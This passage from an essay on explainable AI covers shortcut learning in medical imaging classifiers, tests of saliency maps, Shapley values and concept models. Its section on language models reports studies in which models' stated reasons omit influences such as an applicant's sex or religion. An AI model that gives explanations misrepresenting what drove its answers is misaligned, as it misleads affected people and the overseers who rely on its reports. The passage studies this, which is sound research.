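When the hospital said nothing about pneumonia, the network did about equally well everywhere. The more the hospital predicted the label, the better the network scored at home, and its scores in Indiana were lower. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital, because the researchers changed that relationship themselves. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences in the last column are uncertain.)

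The network from the first experiment could still detect pneumonia. On X-rays from Mount Sinai alone, it had an AUC of 0.805, about the same as a network trained only there, and its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was the highest of any network tested. The AUC of 0.931 was misleading because it partly reflected the network's ability to tell the hospitals apart.

### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

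Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers announced many networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks with similar data. They took 408 X-rays of infected patients from scientific articles and websites, and over 112,000 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH, so every difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The network did very well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays did badly on X-rays from the first two sources, even though its positive and negative cases came from the same region.

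Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network highlighted the left and right markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative picture. The negative picture's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85), and the positive picture's odds fell by a factor of about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the odds, by a factor of about 700, because people in the positive pictures tended to be positioned that way.

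Later studies differ on how easy it is to remove such cues. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) found that networks could still use differences between sources in pictures cropped to the lungs. But *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found differences in sharpness and contrast only in a collection assembled by computer scientists, not in three assembled by medical professionals.

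Testing a network in a new hospital doesn't always reveal a shortcut. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both the original and the new hospital, a network that recognises a patient's sex can use it to predict the disease in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their network's performance. This is plausible, but they showed only that cues such as sex could have helped in the new hospital, not how much they did.

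### Race and other things a network could use

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally believe they can't do this from an X-ray. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms, including at hospitals they hadn't been trained on. Predicting race from body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and using a combination of age, sex, disease and body type gave about 0.65. The networks still did well after the researchers filtered out so much of the image that no anatomy was visible, and in most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole.

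Nobody knows which cue the networks used. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social category that depends on how people see themselves and how others see them, so a network that predicts race from a chest X-ray is presumably tracking something else that correlates with it.

Networks trained for diagnosis may use the same information. An earlier study found that they more often wrongly called Black and female patients healthy. But *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that finding a patient's group or hospital in a network's vectors doesn't show that the network relies on it. Likewise, a successful probe on SmartCredit wouldn't show that Lucie's Twitter followers affected her score. The paper adds that removing the information can do harm as well as good. A patient's age, for example, may be a legitimate clue. *RoentMod* (2026) notes that enlarged hearts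 are more common in older adults and that networks can estimate age from an X-ray.

### Newer models and old shortcuts

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse, by inserting a drain into the chest. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study in which a network had an AUC of 0.940 for pneumothorax on X-rays with drains but 0.770 on those without. The gap suggests that the network relied partly on the drains. Its lower performance without them matters because those patients are the ones who still need a diagnosis.

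*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that models pretrained on large collections of pictures still have this problem. A pneumothorax classifier built on one of them, MedImageInsight, was too confident in one group and not confident enough in the other. The paper also explains why a network with this problem can be doing exactly what it was trained to do. Suppose that 80% of patients with drains have a pneumothorax, compared with 5% of those without, and that a certain shadow is four times as likely in patients with a pneumothorax. Seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by 4, from 4:1 to 16:1 (a probability of 94%) for a patient with a drain, and from 1:19 to 4:19 (17%) for a patient without one. Both figures are right for these patients. But a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department has no drain because nobody has treated them yet,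 and 17% may be too low to alert anyone.

The paper proposes adjusting the network as if both groups had the same rate of disease. If that rate were 50%, the shadow would indicate an 80% chance of disease with or without a drain. The paper reports that this method beat every alternative tested by a large margin, but it requires somebody to know about the drains in advance.

Classifiers take shortcuts with microscope images as well as X-rays. Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* (2026) describes a University of Warwick study of over 8,000 samples from four types of cancer. Networks meant to detect a mutation in the gene BRAF relied partly on signs of another abnormality that often occurs with it. Their accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours with that abnormality. On some tasks, the networks scored just over 80%, while predictions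 based only on the grade that pathologists already give a tumour scored about 75%.

### What the doctor wrote

The Mount Sinai labels may be wrong, because they came from radiologists' reports and nobody examined the patients again to check them. Zech and colleagues labelled 405 of the reports by hand, then trained a program to label the rest. An X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Radiologists differ in how strongly they must suspect pneumonia before they mention it, and an X-ray alone can't establish that a patient has pneumonia, because the diagnosis also depends on symptoms.

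Suppose radiologists mention possible pneumonia in 100 patients, and 60 of them turn out to have it. A network that reproduced the radiologists' labels perfectly would be wrong about the other 40. We could count these as errors about pneumonia, or say that the network correctly predicted what a radiologist would write. SmartCredit similarly learned from assessors' scores, not from whether people repaid their loans.

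A better label can cause a different problem. Many of the Spanish COVID-19 labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. A correct answer for such a patient could be suspicious, because the network may have used the marker in the corner. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether this change in what the label meant explained their network's poor results in Spain. They counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and the network still did badly.

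A network that uses a shortcut may still have an output that is about pneumonia. People often detect one thing by means of another, and even a bad detector can be a detector of pneumonia. But on a teleological theory, if training strengthened a state because it tracked Mount Sinai, that state seems to represent the hospital, even when the final output means pneumonia.

### Pedestrians and red lights

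Some engineers try to avoid these problems by training a network to label the concepts present in a scene, then applying fixed logical rules to those labels to decide what to do. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain how such a system can get every decision right even though its concepts are wrong, which they call a reasoning shortcut.

Imagine a car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. Engineers train it only on whether the driver should have stopped. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian will make the right decision every time. Now put the same network in an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light as long as there are no pedestrians:

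| Scene | What the swapped network reports | Car, with either network | Ambulance, correct network | Ambulance, swapped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The swapped network would drive the ambulance at the pedestrian. More driving data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the two networks control the car in the same way in all four kinds of scene. If someone asked why the car had stopped for a pedestrian, it would also give the wrong reason, citing a red light that wasn't there.

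Extra rules can remove the ambiguity. If engineers add the rule that a red and a green light can't both be showing, the swapped network breaks it when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, because it reports a red light too. Extra tasks can also help. Training on the ambulance's decisions would rule out the swap, since the two networks disagree in the second and third rows. But it wouldn't force the network to detect a red light behind a pedestrian, because both vehicles stop for the pedestrian anyway.

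Training a network on an extra task can rule out fewer misreadings than one might expect. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that must recognise handwritten digits but learns only from sums. Its two examples are a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. It could read the 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right. Asking whether the first digit is larger rules out that reading, but not one in which they are 1, 4, 3 and 6. The researchers say that asking for the product as well as the sum leaves only the correct reading. With just these two examples that isn't quite true, because a network that mixed up 4 and 5 would still get 9 and 20. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison would leave only the correct reading. So would adding more sums, such as 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8, as long as the network reads each digit separately.

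The most direct solution is to label the concepts themselves, for example by telling the network which pictures contain pedestrians. In the studies that Marconato and colleagues review, this removed the shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes but not in one test with real driving scenes. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, and 20 concepts that can each be present or absent have over a million combinations.

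### Knowing the definition

A language model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after a correct definition, they got about 40% of the questions wrong when they had to produce or edit an example of the concept. GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

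We normally take a good definition as evidence that a person has the concept, because people who can explain a rhyme scheme can usually spot a rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the same inference works for a machine only if it misunderstands things in the ways people do. Exams designed for people don't test for misunderstandings that no person has. This argument seems right, and it would hold even if newer models made far fewer of these mistakes than the study's models, from 2024 and early 2025. The 40% figure is harder to interpret, since people who know a definition can also fail to apply it to a difficult question.

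*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk from January 2026, argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, including animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It also argues that these patterns point to something essential in what we mean by "concept". One candidate is the connection between explaining a concept and using it, which is so reliable in people that nobody had much reason to test for it.

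### People use shortcuts too

A defender of the machines can reply that people make mistakes too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Tzur Gueta, ynet, 2026) reports an Israeli study in which medical professionals got only about 37% of difficult X-rays right but remained very confident. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that subtle changes to pictures, designed to fool networks, also led people to make more mistakes when they saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second.

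Classifiers with similar scores can make different errors. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists told real X-rays from artificial ones 75% of the time, while four AI models scored between 57% and 85%. Suppose a model also scored 75%. If its errors were independent of the radiologists', both would be right 0.75 × 0.75 of the time and both wrong 0.25 × 0.25 of the time, so they would agree on 62.5% of the X-rays. Only agreement above that level would suggest that the same X-rays are hard for both.

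Geirhos and colleagues made this comparison in 2020, using silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures like the cat with the skin of an elephant. Different networks made very similar errors, but networks and people agreed little more than chance would predict. The following year, they found that models trained on much more data came closer to people, though a clear gap remained.

People also use shortcuts on purpose. A radiologist who sees a chest drain may well guess that the patient has a collapsed lung. But she knows the drain is a treatment, so she wouldn't take its absence as a sign that a new patient is healthy. If someone told her the drain was there for another reason, she would look at the lung again. A classifier that has learned to rely on drains can't use this information until someone retrains it.

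## Tests of explanations against the model they describe

Suppose a classifier relies on chest drains, but its explanation mentions only the collapsed lung. A doctor would find the explanation sensible, yet it would be false. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output, whether or not that sounds sensible. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the network or its input and checking whether the effect on the output matches the explanation.

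### Heat maps and scrambled networks

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's output. One way to make a heat map is to cover part of the picture, run the network again and record how much the score changes. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* did this with lung scans and a malignancy score. If the original score is 0.9, a spot gets a value of 0.5 when covering it lowers the score to 0.4, and 0.02 when covering it lowers the score to 0.88. The method is slow because the network must run again for each spot covered.

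Gradient methods are faster. They use the calculation behind gradient descent to find how a small change in each pixel would affect a network's score for "cat". For a network that computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ from two pixels, the resulting map is (3, −2). A popular variant, Grad-CAM, does the calculation at a late layer, where each number covers a whole region of the image, so it produces a coarse blob. Guided backpropagation works back to the pixels but discards negative values on the way, which gives crisp outlines of the object.

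A convincing saliency map with crisp outlines may have little to do with the network it describes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and made the maps again at each stage. The scrambled network could no longer recognise a bird, so a map of what the trained network had relied on should have changed. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but the guided backpropagation maps barely did. In a second test, they trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

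Its outlines resembled those drawn by an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. Another method, integrated gradients, can mislead for a different reason, because it roughly multiplies each pixel by its gradient. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels are zero, so the map will be shaped like the digit whatever the gradients are.

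*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network's map may highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this test, because it highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to believe the outline in an ordinary picture of a bird.

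The scrambling test is now a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image network that produces its own maps, and the maps passed, changing substantially. But passing proves little, since a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

In medicine, heat maps can also be compared with experts' markings. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, then scored seven heat-map methods and a separate group of radiologists against the outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often. It did worst on lung lesions and was better than the radiologists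 on consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

These scores don't show whether the maps misrepresented the network. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Grad-CAM may be too coarse to pick out a thin tube. Or the network may have recognised these patients by something else in the picture, in which case a faithful map would have highlighted that and scored low.

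A map can also highlight the right region without explaining much. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky. The maps explaining the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked much alike, and both highlighted the dog's face. Likewise, a map that highlights an inflamed lung can't show whether the network responded to the inflammation or to the brightness of that part of the picture.

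### Sharing credit between income and late payments

Lucie's application is a list of facts, so a heat map is no use to her. She wants to know how much each fact counted. A common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players.

Suppose that a bank's model gives a typical applicant a 0.2 probability of refusal. With a low income alone the probability is 0.5, with late payments alone it is 0.4, and with both it is 0.9. How much each one adds depends on which we introduce first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

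| Order | Low income adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Late payments first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two shares add up to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. This property is attractive because no part of the rise is left out or counted twice.

However, the shares do not show whether the two inputs interact. Separately they add 0.3 and 0.2 to the probability, but together they add 0.7, and the method splits the extra 0.2 equally between them. In a second model, the probability is 0.6 with low income alone, 0.5 with late payments alone and 0.9 with both. The inputs do not interact in this model, yet the shares are again 0.4 and 0.3. If one bank used the first model, another used the second, and both refused anyone above 0.55, Lucie could get a loan from the first bank by clearing her late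 payments (0.5) but not from the second (0.6). She could not tell from the shares whether clearing them would be enough.

The two shares also can't show why the combination matters. Maybe the people whose decisions the model learned from saw late payments as carelessness in someone with a good income and as a sign of real trouble in someone without one.

They also depend on how the bank describes its inputs. Suppose it records both monthly and annual income, and either figure is enough for the model to treat the income as low. Every applicant gets the same result as before, but averaging over the six possible orders now gives late payments 0.33 and each income figure about 0.18. Late payments are now the largest item on the list only because the bank records income twice.

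The number of combinations doubles with every extra input, so software can only estimate the shares for a model like SmartCredit. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 and which is still a standard tool for data in tables. It "removes" an input by filling in values from other applicants, which can produce people who couldn't exist. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that classified real people by race but detected the artificial ones and classified them by something harmless. SHAP's explanations often listed the harmless input as the most important.

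In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods of this kind can do no better than guessing on some questions about how the output would change. The two banks are a simple example. Shapley values give a fair division of the 0.7, but Lucie was asking a different question.

### Concepts chosen by people

A list of input numbers may be the wrong vocabulary for an explanation. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which let people ask about a concept of their own choosing, such as whether stripes matter to a network's label "zebra". The researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, records the network's vectors for them at one layer, and trains a simple probe to separate the two groups. The direction that points from the random side to the striped side, v, stands for stripes. The sensitivity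 of "zebra" to stripes in a picture x is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's vector for the picture, h computes the zebra score from that vector, and ∇h lists how fast the score rises along each coordinate. Let v be (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (2, 1), its sensitivity is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score. If another has the gradient (1, −1), its sensitivity is −0.2, and the same step would lower the score. The final result is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

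To check that a share of, say, 90% is meaningful, researchers repeat the process with random pictures in place of the striped ones. If the resulting directions often reach 90% too, the result for stripes is meaningless. The test can't establish that the direction stands for stripes, because it might stand for contrast if all the striped examples also have strong contrasts. As Räz argues, a set of examples never fully settles which concept the person had in mind. The share also ignores the size of each sensitivity, so 0.02 counts as much as 2. Researchers now often find directions with sparse autoencoders instead, which removes the need to choose examples, but someone still has to name the directions.

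Concept bottleneck models take a stricter approach: the network must predict through named concepts. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built one that graded arthritis in knee X-rays. It first predicted features that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and then computed the grade from those predictions alone. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. A doctor who disagreed about a bone spur could correct that prediction and see how the grade changed.

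Such a model's explanations can be unfaithful even though the grade depends only on the values reported for the named concepts. These values are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and small differences between them can encode other information. Suppose a loan model reports late payments at 0.91 for applicants from one neighbourhood and 0.97 for those from another. A person would read both as "yes". If the final step multiplies the number by 50, the difference of 0.06 adds 3 to the log-odds of refusal, which makes the odds about 20 times higher. The applicant's neighbourhood would then affect the decision, but the explanation would mention only late payments.

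Researchers call this leakage. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues studied a network whose only named concepts were whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. From those two outputs, they could tell odd digits from even ones much better than chance, even for digits other than 4 and 5. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage, but usually makes the model less accurate if the named concepts leave out information needed for the task.

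Newer versions avoid labelling concepts by hand. A language model suggests hundreds of them, and a model such as CLIP scores each picture on them. An Yan and colleagues found in 2023, on eight collections of pictures, that when the list was long, random words worked almost as well as the suggested concepts. So a system can classify birds accurately using a list of sensible names even when the meanings of those names contribute little to its accuracy. Like the network that swapped pedestrians and red lights, such a system needs its concepts tested as well as its final answers.

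### What a language model writes about its own answer

Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences, which anyone can read and question. But a model generates these sentences the same way it generates the rest of its text, so they need testing too.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the man's original description. Its explanations never mentioned sex. The researchers turn this into a general test by changing one concept in a question at a time, measuring how much the answers shift, and correlating the shifts with how often the explanations cite each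 concept. On medical questions, they found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced their answers.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for influences that models leave out of their explanations. One language model proposed factors that might affect a decision, and the researchers tested each by adding it to or removing it from hundreds or thousands of files. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file gave the applicant a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of files, it rejected an applicant, citing a high ratio of debt to income, then approved the same applicant with the same ratio after the sentence about religion changed. Some edits may have changed more than the researchers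 intended, though the researchers rejected 42% of the proposed factors to limit this problem.

Arcuschin and colleagues found omissions of this kind in all seven models they tested, though Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the others. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found mismatches between reasoning and answers on standard tests. Models trained to reason at length before they answer were more faithful, but not entirely so.

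Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain the answers. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer about a patient whose record differed in one or two respects, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure was

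gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an observer who goes from 80% to 86% has made 0.06 of a possible 0.20, a gain of 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. But for 6–15% of the questions, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five observers. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved.

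To check whether the models had used knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 points, from a little over 30%. So a model seems to have some special access to its own reasons, but the unrelated model's explanations provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. Because the unrelated model can't report what produced the original model's answer, most of the gain shows that the explanations were sensible and useful guides to behaviour, but not that they were faithful.

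This also helps reconcile the optimistic result with the one about religion. A factor that changes about four decisions in a hundred hardly affects how well an observer predicts the rest. Explanations can therefore omit it and still score well, even though it would matter a great deal to the people affected by those four decisions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit language models, partly because a model may change both its answer and its explanation when asked the same thing twice. Mayne and colleagues found that this inconsistency limited the gain for Qwen3-32B to 77.8%. The measured gain was only 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had another cause.

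Training can make a model's explanations of itself more faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on one-word explanations chosen by a method that scores inputs. Faithfulness improved on three classification tasks, with some signs of improvement on tasks outside the training. However, a model trained this way learns to reproduce the scoring method's results, and may reproduce its mistakes too.

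### Why the numbers resist explanation

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible interactions. SmartCredit's 100,000 inputs form about five billion pairs, and any pair might interact as income and late payments do. Redundancy makes the interactions harder to find. If low income and late payments were each enough to cause a refusal, removing either one alone would not change the decision, so removing one input at a time would make both seem irrelevant. Similarly, when researchers disable one part of a language model, other parts can compensate.

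There may also be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, as the changing number of San Francisco features suggested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper points out that heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Running the same analysis on a scrambled network, as Adebayo and colleagues did, can expose many of these. This check doesn't help when two incompatible explanations both fit the trained network, and studies of very small networks have found many such explanations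 for the same behaviour.

Even if there were only one correct account of a model, it could be too long for a person to read. A complete table of what a model does with 20 yes-or-no inputs has over a million rows. A list of 20 Shapley values is short enough to read, but it can't represent interactions. Adding a number for every pair makes the list 210 items long and still leaves out interactions among three or more inputs. A brief explanation must therefore give up some accuracy, and how much is acceptable depends on what the person wants to know.

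Finally, Räz notes that some of what a network represents may not correspond to any concept people have. Unless the person can learn a new concept, an explanation then has to use the nearest word, which makes it easier to understand but less accurate.

### Rudin's case for simple models

In 2019, Rudin argued that nobody should try to explain complicated models in high-stakes decisions, because we can use models that people can read instead. She reasoned that an explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, we could use the explanation in the model's place. And if the explanation is right about 90% of applicants, the other 10% can't tell that theirs is false.

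Rudin thinks a readable model is usually no less accurate than a complicated one when the data consist of meaningful facts about a person, though people often assume otherwise. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and can take over 100 facts as input. Rudin and her colleagues found three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, that were about as accurate. In a 2018 competition to explain a complicated model of loan repayment, her team submitted a simple model instead, and it performed about as well as the complicated ones.

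Some errors are also easier to catch in a readable model. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had given the patients with asthma intensive care. Doctors could see the mistake in the model and remove it before anyone relied on it to send patients with asthma home.

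One objection is that this works for tables but not for photographs, since no one can identify a cat with a short list of rules about pixels. Rudin responds by building image networks whose reasoning people can follow. One from her group classifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training pictures. But it compares them in its own vector space, and Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can match parts that don't look alike to a person. *MedicalPatchNet*, a recent classifier for chest X-rays, scores patches of each X-ray separately. One can see exactly how much each patch contributed, but what the network responded to within the patch is as unclear as it was with the husky.

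Zachary Lipton raised a different objection in 2018, that simple kinds of model aren't always easy to understand. A weighted sum of 5,000 inputs is no easier to understand than a small network. This limits Rudin's proposal to short models, a limit she would probably accept.

Someone could also defend approximate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that should answer certain questions about the original, with a stated margin of error. This standard is reasonable for an engineer looking for faults in a network, but less satisfactory for Lucie, who has only one application and can't tell whether it falls within the margin.

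The philosopher Alex John London questions whether high-stakes decisions need explanations at all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. London thinks we should likewise judge a diagnostic system by whether it has proved accurate in careful trials. This is persuasive for a patient who mainly wants to get better, provided the trials would have revealed shortcuts such as the hospital's marker. But a rejected applicant also wants to know what to change and whether the bank treated her fairly, and she couldn't learn either from a trial of the model's overall accuracy.

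The bank could use a short scoring sheet to answer those questions, at least about the calculation. But if it had fitted the sheet to the assessors' old scores, the sheet would still contain their prejudices.

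## What explanations do for the people who receive them

A short, faithful explanation can still fail the person who receives it, for instance by answering a question they didn't ask. The people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't know it, yet Miller (2017) thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. So in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* he surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to find out how people explain things to one another.

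### What people ask for

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, which Miller calls a foil. Lucie might ask why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, or why it refused her rather than her neighbour. Suppose they both have low incomes, but only Lucie has paid late. Her late payments answer the question about the neighbour, even if her income lowered her score just as much. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that such a question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

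People rarely want all the causes. They expect one or two, and their biases affect which ones they pick. They also find statistics unsatisfying without a cause to explain them. If the bank tells Lucie that people who spend as she does often fail to repay, she will want to know why they do. A good explainer also starts from what the other person seems to know already, which a bank can't do if it sends everyone the same letter.

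These findings describe what people expect, which may differ from what helps them. If Lucie was refused only because of the combination of her income and late payments, a letter that gave her income as the reason would meet her expectations but hide that clearing her late payments could be enough. So researchers have to measure an explanation's effects. It might help someone predict what the model will do in the next case, judge when to trust its advice, or contest its decision, or it might just leave them satisfied. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, since a questionnaire is enough. To measure trust properly, researchers have to include some wrong advice and see who rejects it.

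### When the model is wrong

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians judged two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see image explanations as well.

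Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the models added or took away:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the loss from the biased model by only about 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But the clinicians who saw explanations still did much worse with the biased model than with no model.

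The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Perhaps many clinicians saw a highlight somewhere on the chest and took it as support for a diagnosis of pneumonia.

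Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right.

Understanding a model doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, also in 2021, had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at following them when they should. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. This counts against Rudin's argument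 that errors are easier to catch in a readable model. She could reply that the doctors who spotted the mistake about asthma had time to study the model before anyone used it, whereas the people in this study were estimating prices.

Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnose chest X-rays with AI advice. The explanation for the advice was either a box around the relevant part of the X-ray or a set of similar X-rays from earlier patients. When the advice was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with similar X-rays. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with similar X-rays.

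The boxes could give physicians a higher average score without helping them spot bad advice. If the advice were right 90% of the time, physicians would score 0.9 × 92.8 + 0.1 × 23.6, or about 85.9%, with boxes, and about 79.4% with similar X-rays. A hospital with a very accurate model might reasonably choose the boxes, but it shouldn't count on them to protect patients when the model fails.

### Studies in which explanations helped

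*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies of clinicians and rated only eight of them, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Some of the gain from the prediction may have come from practice, since the conditions came one after another.

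In a survey, 97 clinicians said that they understood and trusted the heat maps made by Grad-CAM. The survey didn't test whether the maps improved their decisions. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, which is a reason to be wary of that trust.

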